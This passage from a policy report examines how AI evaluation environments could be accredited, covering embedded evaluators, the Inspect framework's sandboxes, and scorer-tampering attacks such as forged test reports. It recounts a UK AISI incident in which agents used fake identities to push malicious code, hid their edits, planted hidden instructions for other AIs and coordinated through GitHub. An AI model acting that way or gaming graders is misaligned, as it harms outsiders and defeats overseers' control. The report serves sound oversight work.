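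In a pilot that began on 21 July, after the breach, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. In three weeks they found several new weaknesses, though they have not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The pilot shows that two people with access to the code can find things the developer missed, but it doesn't show that they would have found the one flaw that mattered in July.

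The timing of an inspection matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model just before release could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells this kind of work, but the dates support its argument. The environment had been failing since May, so a certificate issued only at release would have come too late.

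OpenAI now makes some of these checks itself. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors every internal use that involves tools, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. The escape tests are close to what an accreditor would do, except that OpenAI chooses the attackers and judges the results.

### Three places to run a test

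An accreditor could inspect an environment on the developer's premises, or an evaluator could run the test on its own machines and reach the model over a network. The test could also run in a secure facility that belongs to neither the developer nor the evaluator.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts, outsider inspects | The weights stay put, and the inspector can examine the environment that the developer really uses | The developer controls the machines and can change them after the visit |
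| Evaluator hosts, model answers remotely | The evaluator controls the tasks, scorer, reruns and its own logs | The evaluator cannot easily confirm which model is answering, and containment becomes its job |
| Neutral facility hosts | Neither side can quietly alter the environment or the logs | The developer must trust the facility with its model, and someone must check the facility |

Remote access suits the billing test well. The evaluator would keep the expected dates on its own machine, repeat the test as often as its budget allowed, and save every command. But it would learn nothing about the environments in which the developer runs its own tests, which were the ones that failed in July. The misconfigured tests that Anthropic and Meta disclosed show that moving a test to an outside firm does not guarantee containment either.

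A neutral facility seems best in theory but is the hardest to build, because the developer would have to hand over its weights or rely on hardware that runs a model without revealing it. Charnock and colleagues think such hardware could help, but say it needs to become more efficient for large computations and still requires all parties to be online at once.

In all three arrangements, the evaluator also needs enough access to the model. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make it more specific.

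- AL1 lets evaluators send the model requests and read its answers, with minimal information about how it works. Charnock and colleagues match this to what the Code calls "best practice" and suggest it for minor updates or low-risk models.
- AL2 adds a limited view of the model's internals and substantial information. It corresponds to "the state of the art" and might suit a release with a significant jump in capability.
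- AL3 opens the model's internals fully, allows evaluators to retrain it, and comes with comprehensive information. It corresponds to the Code's "more innovative" processes and might suit cases where the decision to release depends on the result.

Under this reading, a company could satisfy the phrase "best practice" with the lowest of the three levels of access. Charnock and colleagues say the matching may change over time.

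Deeper access helps evaluators assess models that can detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need to see inside such a model because it could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. A developer can offer some of these tools through a controlled interface without handing over the weights.

The levels mainly describe access to the model, though, and someone certifying an environment needs the scorer's code, the network rules and the logs. An evaluator with full access to a model's internals might still not know that the model's sandbox shares a server with a thousand others.

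*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) comes closer to what an accreditor needs. The report, written for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, rates six types of access against seven security risks. The types include access to evaluation data, computing infrastructure and the model's internals, and the risks include theft of the model, stolen login details, and access that persists after the work is over. The report also pairs the risks with safeguards and assigns these to the developer, the evaluator or both. An accreditor that wanted to inspect the billing test's sandbox could look up infrastructure access and agree in advance to, say, accounts that expire when the inspection ends.

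The matrix helps with the developers' most reasonable objection, because it lets them argue about a particular risk instead of refusing access altogether. But all seven of its risks come from giving outsiders too much access, and it omits the risk that a developer shows them too little. The security risks are still real, but Google supported the project and staff of AI developers took part in the workshops behind it, which may help explain the emphasis.

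### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea and promised "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. This arrangement could combine the developer's computing power with an outsider's judgement. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) soon asked whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight.

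Within a week of the pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an industry group. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. The developer does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and does not make payment depend on the findings.
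2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them disagree in public.
3. Evaluators can describe their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the board without a filter. The developer may remove only material that would harm certain interests, such as security or privacy, and only for a limited time.
4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
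5. Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with employees.

Many of the signatories run evaluation organisations and would gain work and influence from such terms. The letter's conditions are still sensible, but while they protect evaluators from retaliation, they include no similar protection for the employees who talk to them.

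In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC (2026) that they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was still committed to embedding assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

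The two accounts could both be true, since a policy on sensitive information could also govern what employees tell an evaluator. CNBC reported both without establishing which was right. Under either account, employees who don't know what they may say will probably tell an accreditor less, and they are often the people who know which test environments haven't been checked for months.

### What OpenAI has contracted since

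On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed of these agreements. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to subvert their training or oversight and whether OpenAI could detect it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and also intends to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

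These assignments concern models, monitoring and safeguards. Transluce's comes closest to checking an evaluation environment, but it involves finding out what a test omits rather than whether an agent can tamper with it.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot ask it to remove a finding for being unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any removal affects its conclusions. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood had no right to disclose on their own what OpenAI had removed.

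The terms for talking to staff are tighter. Apollo cannot publish anything it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. For example, if an employee mentioned that a certain sandbox often leaked, Apollo could look into it but could not publish the claim on the employee's word alone.

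Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

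OpenAI meets the condition in the Forum's letter on using several organisations, partly meets the one on transparency, and falls well short of the one on access. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. Transluce's chief executive had signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted a role in which, Mother Jones reports, OpenAI approves in advance the models, documents and researchers Transluce may see. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission for access may not be able to insist on its own minimum conditions.

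### The developers' case, and a reply

Developers can fairly argue that they know best how to test their models. For example, OpenAI's May 2026 playbook reports that some models perform much better on long tasks when the software around them condenses earlier work so that they don't lose track of it. An outside evaluator who left out that feature would underestimate what the model can do, which could be dangerous in a test of hacking ability.

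Under the playbook, evaluators should state what claim a test supports, which model, tools and safeguards they used, how large the budget was, and how they tried to draw out the model's full ability. They should also look for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance, and report how confirmed cases changed the score. These are good rules, and they would expose several of the choices described above, such as presenting a test run on a small budget as a fair trial.

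But its list of what to report doesn't include the network rules, who hosted the test or who could edit the logs. A report on ExploitGym could have followed every recommendation without mentioning how the environment kept its agents off the internet. OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to run at least one baseline on its own product, Codex. This is a reasonable way to get good performance, but it lets OpenAI influence how evaluators configure tests that it doesn't host.

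Embedding gives assessors access, but that does not settle the matter (Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026). METR and Redwood had access to far more of the July records than they could read. An assessor may also examine one training run thoroughly and learn little about the others. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Access provides evidence about an environment only if it produces something definite, such as the details of attempted attacks that a certificate would list.

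### The six questions, put to developers

| Question | Developer's own staff | Outsider embedded in the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker? | The developer | The developer. OpenAI chose its four assessors and, in many cases, approves individual team members |
| Who pays it? | The developer | It varies. METR took no payment for its Hugging Face work, while Anthropic pays its embedded assessor |
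| Who can cut off its access? | Managers, who can reassign staff | The developer, subject to the contract |
| Did it build, or does it run, what it checks? | Yes, or its colleagues did | No, but it relies on the developer's systems and records |
| Who controls publication? | The developer | The assessor writes the report, and the developer can seek to remove confidential parts |
| Who checks the checker? | At OpenAI, an internal safety group and a board committee may review decisions | Nobody with formal authority, though a voluntary standard, AEF-1, sets minimum terms |

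Developers that check themselves do badly on all six questions, though a detailed declaration from them would save an outside accreditor much work. Embedding improves the answers on authorship and publication but leaves those on selection and access mostly unchanged.

A developer could change some of this without moving its model weights. Once the runs had finished, it could let an accreditor choose which ones to examine. It could also copy the logs, as the agents worked, to a machine outside the developer's control. And it could let the accreditor instruct its strongest internal model, with the filters off, to attack the environment. These measures would not have guaranteed finding the unknown flaw before July, but the earlier breakouts would have been in records that people outside OpenAI were also reading.

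## Inspect and other shared evaluation tools

Several organisations that test AI systems build their environments with the same software, Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made public in May 2024. Its users include METR, Apollo Research and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI for the US government. This shared software could save an accreditor a lot of work, but the accreditor would still need to check each environment, because building one with Inspect doesn't guarantee that it is sound.

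### How a test runs in Inspect

An evaluation in UK AISI's *Inspect* has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, called samples; a solver, which produces an answer to each sample; and a scorer, which grades the answers. The billing test would be a single sample, with an agent as the solver.

1. Inspect creates a sandbox and copies the billing program into it.
2. Inspect sends the instruction to the model, which often runs on its developer's servers. The model replies by asking to use a tool, such as the command line.
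3. The tool's own code runs in Inspect's main process, outside the sandbox. It sends the model's command into the sandbox, and Inspect returns the output to the model.
4. After the agent stops, the scorer also runs in the main process. To run the twelve tests, it has to send a command into a sandbox, and Houlamy and colleagues note that scorers typically use the one the agent has been working in.
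5. Inspect writes the transcript and the score to a log.

The arrangement keeps the scorer's code away from the agent, but the agent may still have access to the evidence the scorer uses. If the scorer runs the tests in the sandbox and accepts the reported results, the conftest.py trick still works. In Inspect, whoever writes the evaluation decides whether to score it that way.

### Sandbox providers

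Inspect relies on software called a provider to start a sandbox, run commands in it, move files in and out, and remove it afterwards. UK AISI lists eight providers. Two come with Inspect and the other six are separate packages.

One of the two built-in providers, "local", gives no isolation. It runs the agent's commands in the same file system as the evaluation and under the account of whoever started it. In the billing test, the agent could therefore open any file that person could open, including the expected dates if they were stored on that machine. Inspect saves its logs in a folder beside the evaluation by default, so the agent might be able to edit those too. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* advises using "local" only when the whole evaluation is already inside another sandbox.

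Switching the billing test from "docker", the other built-in provider, to "local" means changing one word. The person running the test can do this when starting it, because a provider named then overrides the one in the task. The task's files, and so their fingerprints, would stay the same. A certificate therefore has to name the provider, and the accreditor has to check which one each run used.

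The provider can also affect an honest agent's score. Suppose the scorer gives the repaired program 30 seconds to run and gets no result. The program may be too slow, or the sandbox may have stopped responding. Inspect now lets a provider report which of these happened, but some providers don't. In UK AISI's sample code, the scorer then counts the missing result as a wrong answer, so a correct repair could fail under one provider and pass under another.

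### The Sandboxing Toolkit

In August 2025, UK AISI released three of these providers as a set, with guidance on choosing between them. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes one for Docker Compose, which runs small groups of containers, one for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, and one for Proxmox, which runs virtual machines. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so it isolates an agent more strongly than a container. UK AISI recommends the Proxmox option for high-risk tests.

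The guidance treats isolation as three separate choices. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code. Host isolation keeps it from escaping to the host machine, and network isolation controls which outside systems it can reach. The billing test might need strict network isolation but little tooling isolation, since the agent has to run code. A test of hacking ability would also need strong host isolation.

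In 2025, UK AISI was mainly concerned that agents might damage infrastructure by accident, though it was already studying models that might attack their sandboxes on purpose. It also acknowledged that an agent might one day attack Inspect itself from inside the sandbox. Inspect has to read whatever the sandbox sends back, so such an attack would exploit the same kind of weakness as the oversized number that could exhaust a scorer's memory.

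The sandbox providers in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* run each sample on the machines of a cloud company, either Daytona or Modal, while Inspect itself runs on the tester's computer. This is convenient for testers without their own servers, but an accreditor would have to consider the cloud company's security too. UK AISI designed its own Kubernetes provider around its own systems, and its *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* warns other organisations that they may have to adapt it.

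### How Inspect compares with other frameworks

Houlamy and colleagues compared SplitBench with Inspect and several other frameworks, including METR's Task Standard (a common format for agent tasks), the SWE-bench harness (which runs and grades that benchmark) and Harbor (which Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE use). The table below covers two of the six classes of attack. "Partly" means that the framework prevents the attack in part or leaves prevention to whoever writes the task.

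| Framework | Where the agent's code runs during grading | Prevents forged reports? | Prevents interference between test cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Typically the sandbox the agent worked in | Partly | Partly |
| METR Task Standard | The agent's container, with separate user accounts for agent and scorer | Partly | No |
| SWE-bench harness | A fresh container with the agent's patch added | Partly | No |
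| Harbor, as in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | The agent's container | No | No |
| Harbor, as in DeepSWE | A separate container with the agent's patch added | No | No |
| Harbor with Rewardkit Worker | The grading container, under an account with few privileges | Partly | Partly |
| SplitBench | A fresh container for each case, with the answers elsewhere | Yes | Yes |

The SWE-bench harness uses a fresh container but reads the result from the test log. According to a comment in its code, a patch can print lines that look like passes. The harness catches these only if the test command also ends in an error. Rewardkit Worker, which Harbor's developers proposed in October 2026, stops the submitted code from reporting its own result. However, the answers stay in the same container as that code, behind file permissions, and each task's author decides whether to use the Worker.

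Houlamy and colleagues built the framework that has the best ratings in the table, and they compared the frameworks on the attacks it was designed to stop. The ratings are also based on the frameworks' designs, not on measured results. They tried 429 prepared attacks on the original Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE graders, which accepted 230 of them, but they didn't run a similar test on Inspect. SplitBench's "yes" for forged reports also has an exception, because most of the converted DeepSWE tasks still rely on the old software's report on existing features.

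The "partly" rating for Inspect covers too wide a range to be very useful to an accreditor. An author could write the billing test so that the scorer accepts whatever report it finds in the agent's sandbox. But Inspect also allows several containers in one test, so a more careful author could copy the repaired program into a second, clean container, run it there without a network, and compare the dates outside it. The first test would be easy to cheat and the second much harder, but both authors could truthfully say they had used Inspect.

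### Why a tool cannot accredit

An evaluation tool can't detect whether a tester has set it up properly for the claim they want to make, just as an excellent voltmeter can't detect whether a laboratory has attached it to the right part of a coffee pot.

For example, if a Docker test comes without a configuration, Inspect generates one that cuts off the network. If the test's developer supplies a configuration, perhaps only to limit memory, it replaces Inspect's completely, and Docker's default settings allow internet access. UK AISI warns users about this. Inspect can't block internet access for every test because some evaluations need it, so someone has to decide whether the billing test does.

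Inspect refuses some configurations, such as very old versions of Docker, but its version check covers only the features Inspect needs, and users have to install security updates themselves. Inspect also blocks write access to the host, but the line that lifts this block also turns off the checks on folders that are meant to be read-only. Because Inspect has an open-source licence (MIT), a tester who dislikes a check can delete it. These safeguards protect a careful tester from mistakes, but they don't provide the power an accreditor needs to refuse a tester who disagrees.

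No one takes responsibility for the result either. The MIT licence provides no warranty, and UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), released in May 2026, was still labelled "Beta". A tester can publish a score from Inspect without anyone at the institute having seen the test. Under the Sandboxing Toolkit, senior managers and technical leads choose the safeguards case by case.

Even a tool with a much stricter design needs someone to check how people use it. In the SplitBench study, one AI agent converted each task following detailed rules, and a second agent reviewed the conversion. The reviewer raised problems with 173 of the 180 conversions that were eventually approved. Most of these problems concerned fidelity to the original test, but 67 tasks had at least one security problem, despite rules written to prevent such problems.

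### What an accreditor could take from a tool

An accreditor would still be better off with shared tools, because it could start from a reference design and ask testers to explain where they depart from it. UK AISI published a candidate in June 2026, and *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes its five layers. "Evaluate" is Inspect, and "Isolate" covers the sandboxes. "Connect" sits between researchers and the companies that host the models, "Run" gives researchers a place to work, and "Scale" supplies the computing power for large open models. "Connect" would be especially useful to an accreditor because it lets an organisation audit its calls to models. An auditor could compare those calls with the evaluation log to look for runs that the tester left out.

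The Playbook describes how one institute works at present, so a departure from it isn't necessarily a fault. A set of conformance tests would give firmer answers. Houlamy and colleagues put every converted task through four kinds of trial, which would also suit the billing test:

- The official repair must pass.
- The unrepaired program must fail.
- A plausible but wrong repair must get the same verdict as under the original grader. An accreditor with no original to compare against would require it to fail. One such repair might accept 29 February 2100, although 2100 isn't a leap year. If it passes, the twelve tests are too weak.
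- An attempt to tamper with the grading must fail.

Sandbox providers need their own security tests, because Inspect's rules for them mostly cover how they run commands, handle files and report errors. The "local" provider is legitimate under those rules even though it isolates nothing. A security suite would try to reach a forbidden address, read a file on the host machine and leave a message for the next sample, and "local" would fail it immediately.

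A shared log format would help too. An inspector who has learned to read one tester's Inspect logs can read another's, and UK AISI lists add-ons for searching them, including Scout from Meridian Labs and Docent from Transluce. But logs in a shared format can still be untrustworthy, because the tester holds the file and could change it. Inspect lets users edit scores, which has honest uses such as correcting a scorer's mistake. An accreditor would therefore want a copy of the log made as soon as the run ended.

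Finally, anyone can read public code before a test begins, including outsiders with no access to the developer. The system under test may also have seen the code during training. Designs that depend on keeping the scoring method secret from the system are therefore a poor fit for a public tool.

### Many eyes and shared flaws

More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, and METR and Apollo each have their own reasons to notice when it goes wrong. A small team writing private software would struggle to match that scrutiny, but a flaw in Inspect that everyone misses reaches all its users.

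NIST describes a flaw of this kind in SWE-bench Verified, where agents could find later fixes in a project's stored history. Every tester that used the environment unchanged would have had the same leak, so agreement between their scores would not have revealed it.

A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose ten testers each write their own tool, and each tool independently has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw. On average, one tester is affected. There is a 65% chance that at least one is (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but almost no chance that all ten are. Now suppose they share one tool, and scrutiny by many people has reduced the chance of such a flaw to 2%. The average falls to 0.2 testers, but there is now a 2% chance that all ten are affected, leaving no unaffected tester whose results might expose the flaw.

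These numbers are invented, and they overstate the benefit of separate tools, which are rarely independent. Many of them, including SplitBench, use Docker and would share any flaw in it. Still, the calculation suggests that testers should share a tool for everyday work while an accreditor checks some of their results with a different one. Meridian Labs offers a package that runs Harbor's tasks in Inspect, which would make such comparisons easier. A difference between the two results would point to a fault in one of the tools, although a weak test in the task itself would distort both results.

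Shared code also makes repairs faster, since the maintainers can fix a flaw once for everyone. But a certificate that names an exact version of Inspect lapses when the tester installs a security update, which gives the tester a reason to delay the update. The accreditor would need a quick procedure for updates, perhaps rerunning the conformance tests within a few days and searching more fully for new attacks later.

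### Who maintains the code

UK AISI created Inspect, and the code is in the UK government's GitHub account, but the institute doesn't do all the work. In *Case study*, Allaire (2024), then a staff engineer at the institute and the project's leader, described Inspect as a way for researchers and safety organisations to collaborate. By June 2026, UK AISI was crediting him as Inspect's creator and as a founder of Meridian Labs. Meridian now maintains several important add-ons, including the cloud sandboxes, the Scout log reader and a package that runs the coding agents Claude Code and Codex inside Inspect.

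Other add-ons come from elsewhere. Anthropic, whose own models are tested with Inspect, owns Petri, a framework for testing alignment. In *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, a report to the charitable funding site Manifund, an independent developer counts 56 of his changes that the maintainers accepted across Inspect and its related projects, and says that Meridian based its Harbor package on his work. An accreditor would therefore have to examine each package separately, and above all find out who can approve changes to it.

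A different organisation, the non-profit Arcadia Impact, runs Inspect Evals, the main collection of ready-made tests. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* names Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute as partners in creating it. Arcadia Impact at one point asked donors for $50,000 to keep the project going while it looked for more varied funding. That is a small sum for a project on which two governments rely: the funding request, *Inspect Evals*, lists UK AISI, METR and CAISI among its users. A maintainer short of money may be slow to repair a faulty test. According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, the project no longer accepts code for new tests and instead asks authors to add their finished work to a register. An accreditor shouldn't treat an entry in that register as a certificate.

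UK AISI and Meridian maintain Inspect, so they know its weak points and usually hear of new ones first. That knowledge would help them accredit environments built with Inspect, but they would be checking their own work. If they found a serious flaw in Inspect, they might have to suspend every certificate that depended on it, which would give them a reason to call the flaw minor. They would also find Inspect environments easier to approve than unfamiliar ones, so testers would move to Inspect, and a flaw in it would then affect more of them.

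The maintainers could instead write the conformance tests and let the accreditor decide who passes, just as ISO writes standards but leaves certification to other bodies. The maintainers would promise to tell the accreditor about any flaw as soon as they learn of it. The accreditor would add attacks that the maintainers hadn't seen and pay people who had never worked on Inspect to try to break it.

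## Government AI institutes as accreditors

A government institute could accredit evaluation environments. It sells no AI models and doesn't need fees from the companies that do. UK AISI is the best-equipped candidate, but it helps maintain Inspect, and Inspect's maintainers would do better to leave accreditation to someone else. In July 2026, AI agents in one of UK AISI's own test environments also tried to attack people outside the test.

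### Three institutes and a network

UK AISI is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* says the institute cannot approve or ban a model, and Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes its guidance as nonbinding. Developers let it test models before release under voluntary agreements. The government funds it, and The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts its funding at £360 million and its staff at about 100.

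The institute's plans include helping to develop standards but not accrediting those who meet them. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) says that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It wants to help industry develop good practice that could later inform formal standards.

CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Developers can ignore voluntary standards, so this mandate alone doesn't let CAISI require inspections. Its budget this year is about $10 million, compared with about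 $480 million for UK AISI, though the UK figure may cover several years. CAISI could draw on the experience of NIST, which already designates American testing bodies to telecom regulators. In October, UK AISI named a partner called the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which may be CAISI under a new name.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute has contributed guidance on how to test whole AI systems, including how to build realistic test environments. This guidance is not accreditation, though Singapore has a separate programme for AI testing firms.

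All three institutes belong to an international network. NIST says CAISI founded it in November 2024, and the UK is coordinating it in 2026. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. The members try to agree on how to measure what AI systems can do, but they have not set up the network to approve anyone's tests.

### What a government institute could do well

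An accreditor needs people who are good at getting around defences, and UK AISI has many of them. The Indian Express reports that the institute's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and that one team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Checking a scorer or a sandbox also requires thinking like an attacker, though it is a different job from breaking a model's safeguards.

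UK AISI can also use stronger attackers than most outsiders. Because it is a trusted testing partner, developers can turn off their anti-hacking filters for it, so it would lose fewer trials to them than Houlamy and colleagues did. It can also start testing early. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Early access matters because an environment can fail long before release, as OpenAI's ExploitGym did.

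A government institute can also keep an environment's contents secret more easily than a private firm can. Some environments contain working attacks or instructions for making weapons, and their owners could reasonably refuse to show these to a private firm. UK AISI recruits partly from the intelligence agencies and works with Britain's national security bodies. Staff with security clearance could inspect such an environment without making its contents public.

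Finally, the institute doesn't lose income when it gives a developer bad news, because its budget comes from ministers.

### The UK institute's incident

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with one it already used. It asked AI agents to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. Each agent ran in a virtual machine isolated from the institute's other systems. UK AISI had given the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools and match what a human attacker could do. It had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

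UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents acted against real people or organisations without UK AISI's approval. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, many of them steps in a single attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs involving its model, Claude Mythos 5, so readers can break down the total.

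| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence. If UK AISI divided the runs evenly among them, each model had about nine. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would still have about a 12% chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

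In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent files and messages to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find.

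One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

UK AISI's security staff noticed the behaviour on 28 July, about three days after it began, when their general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, the institute had stopped every run and isolated the machines. It found no resulting harm, but said that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm in them had depended on human vigilance.

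The report gives several causes. Some task prompts contained mistakes that made an agent believe it could not solve the challenge without going outside the permitted scope, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. UK AISI had no monitoring built to watch the runs live and block actions, and it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

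### A sound sandbox and an unsafe test

UK AISI found that none of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's systems. A certificate stating that the virtual machines kept agents away from the institute's other computers would therefore have been accurate throughout the incident, even while an agent was using fake identities against a stranger on GitHub.

Singh and colleagues' weakest-link rule explains why. A claim that the test would not harm outsiders depends on the sandbox, the network rules, and someone being able to intervene. The network rules let agents reach the public, and nobody was watching the runs live, so no evidence about the sandbox, however strong, could have raised the grade for that claim.

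Isolation also failed to keep the runs separate. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but they could all reach GitHub, and some used it to pass on accounts and advice. Houlamy and colleagues class this as misuse of permitted access. If a later agent had solved the challenge with that help, its score would have reflected the work of more than one agent. An accreditor who examined each virtual machine separately would have missed the sharing.

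The main weaknesses would have been much easier to find than the unknown flaw behind the Hugging Face breach. An inspector could have seen from the configuration that UK AISI had chosen to allow internet access. The inspector could then have asked who would notice if an agent contacted a stranger, and learned that only general security monitoring was in place to detect this.

UK AISI says that such settings were common practice in evaluations of advanced AI, so an inspector who had run similar tests might have seen them as normal and not objected. An accreditor therefore needs at least some people who are not used to how AI testers work.

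The mistakes in the prompts would have been harder to catch. A scripted solution could still have solved the challenge, because a script doesn't depend on what the prompt tells the agent. To find the mistakes, someone would have had to compare each step of the intended solution with the rules in the prompt. UK AISI now plans extra checks that tasks are correctly specified and that agents can solve them by the intended route.

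Checking a sample of runs afterwards might not have helped either. An accreditor who read 10 of the 122 transcripts at random would have had about a 41% chance of missing all 10 affected runs. UK AISI searched the full set with automated scanning and expert review. An accreditor could ask for the same, but stopping an attack before it reached its target would still require live monitoring.

### What later investigations found

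UK AISI investigated its own incident and was unusually frank in its report, which it published within a week of the discovery. The report named the models and admitted AISI's own misjudgements. The security expert Bruce Schneier praised the report's lessons for the future and called AISI "a good group", according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that detecting unsanctioned behaviour by models after the fact would not be enough, according to Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026).

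The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, and that it was resuming most of its work. The National Cyber Security Centre had supported the changes, but it is part of the same government as AISI.

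On 23 October, UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation for UK AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A tester therefore cannot rely on an agent to recognise outsiders and leave them alone. UK AISI (2026) likewise concludes that environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

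When Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, while the rate for three other models ranged from 0% to 13%, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. An accreditor who had tested the environment with only the best behaved of those models might have found nothing wrong with it.

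Both analyses came from organisations with a stake in the result. UK AISI ran the test and Anthropic made the model, so each could gain from blaming the other's part in what happened. On 4 August, UK AISI announced that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review but had not settled the scope. On 25 October, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) still described the review as upcoming. METR does not appear to have published a scope or findings. METR's signed agreement with Anthropic covers four other incidents, in which a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet during tests built by an outside partner.

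UK AISI reopened most of its tests before anyone outside government had published a review of its environments. That may have been reasonable, since it had paused the riskiest work for about two months and fixed the faults it had found. But a developer that had done the same would have faced questions about reviewing its own environments.

### What the institutes' guidance asks of environments

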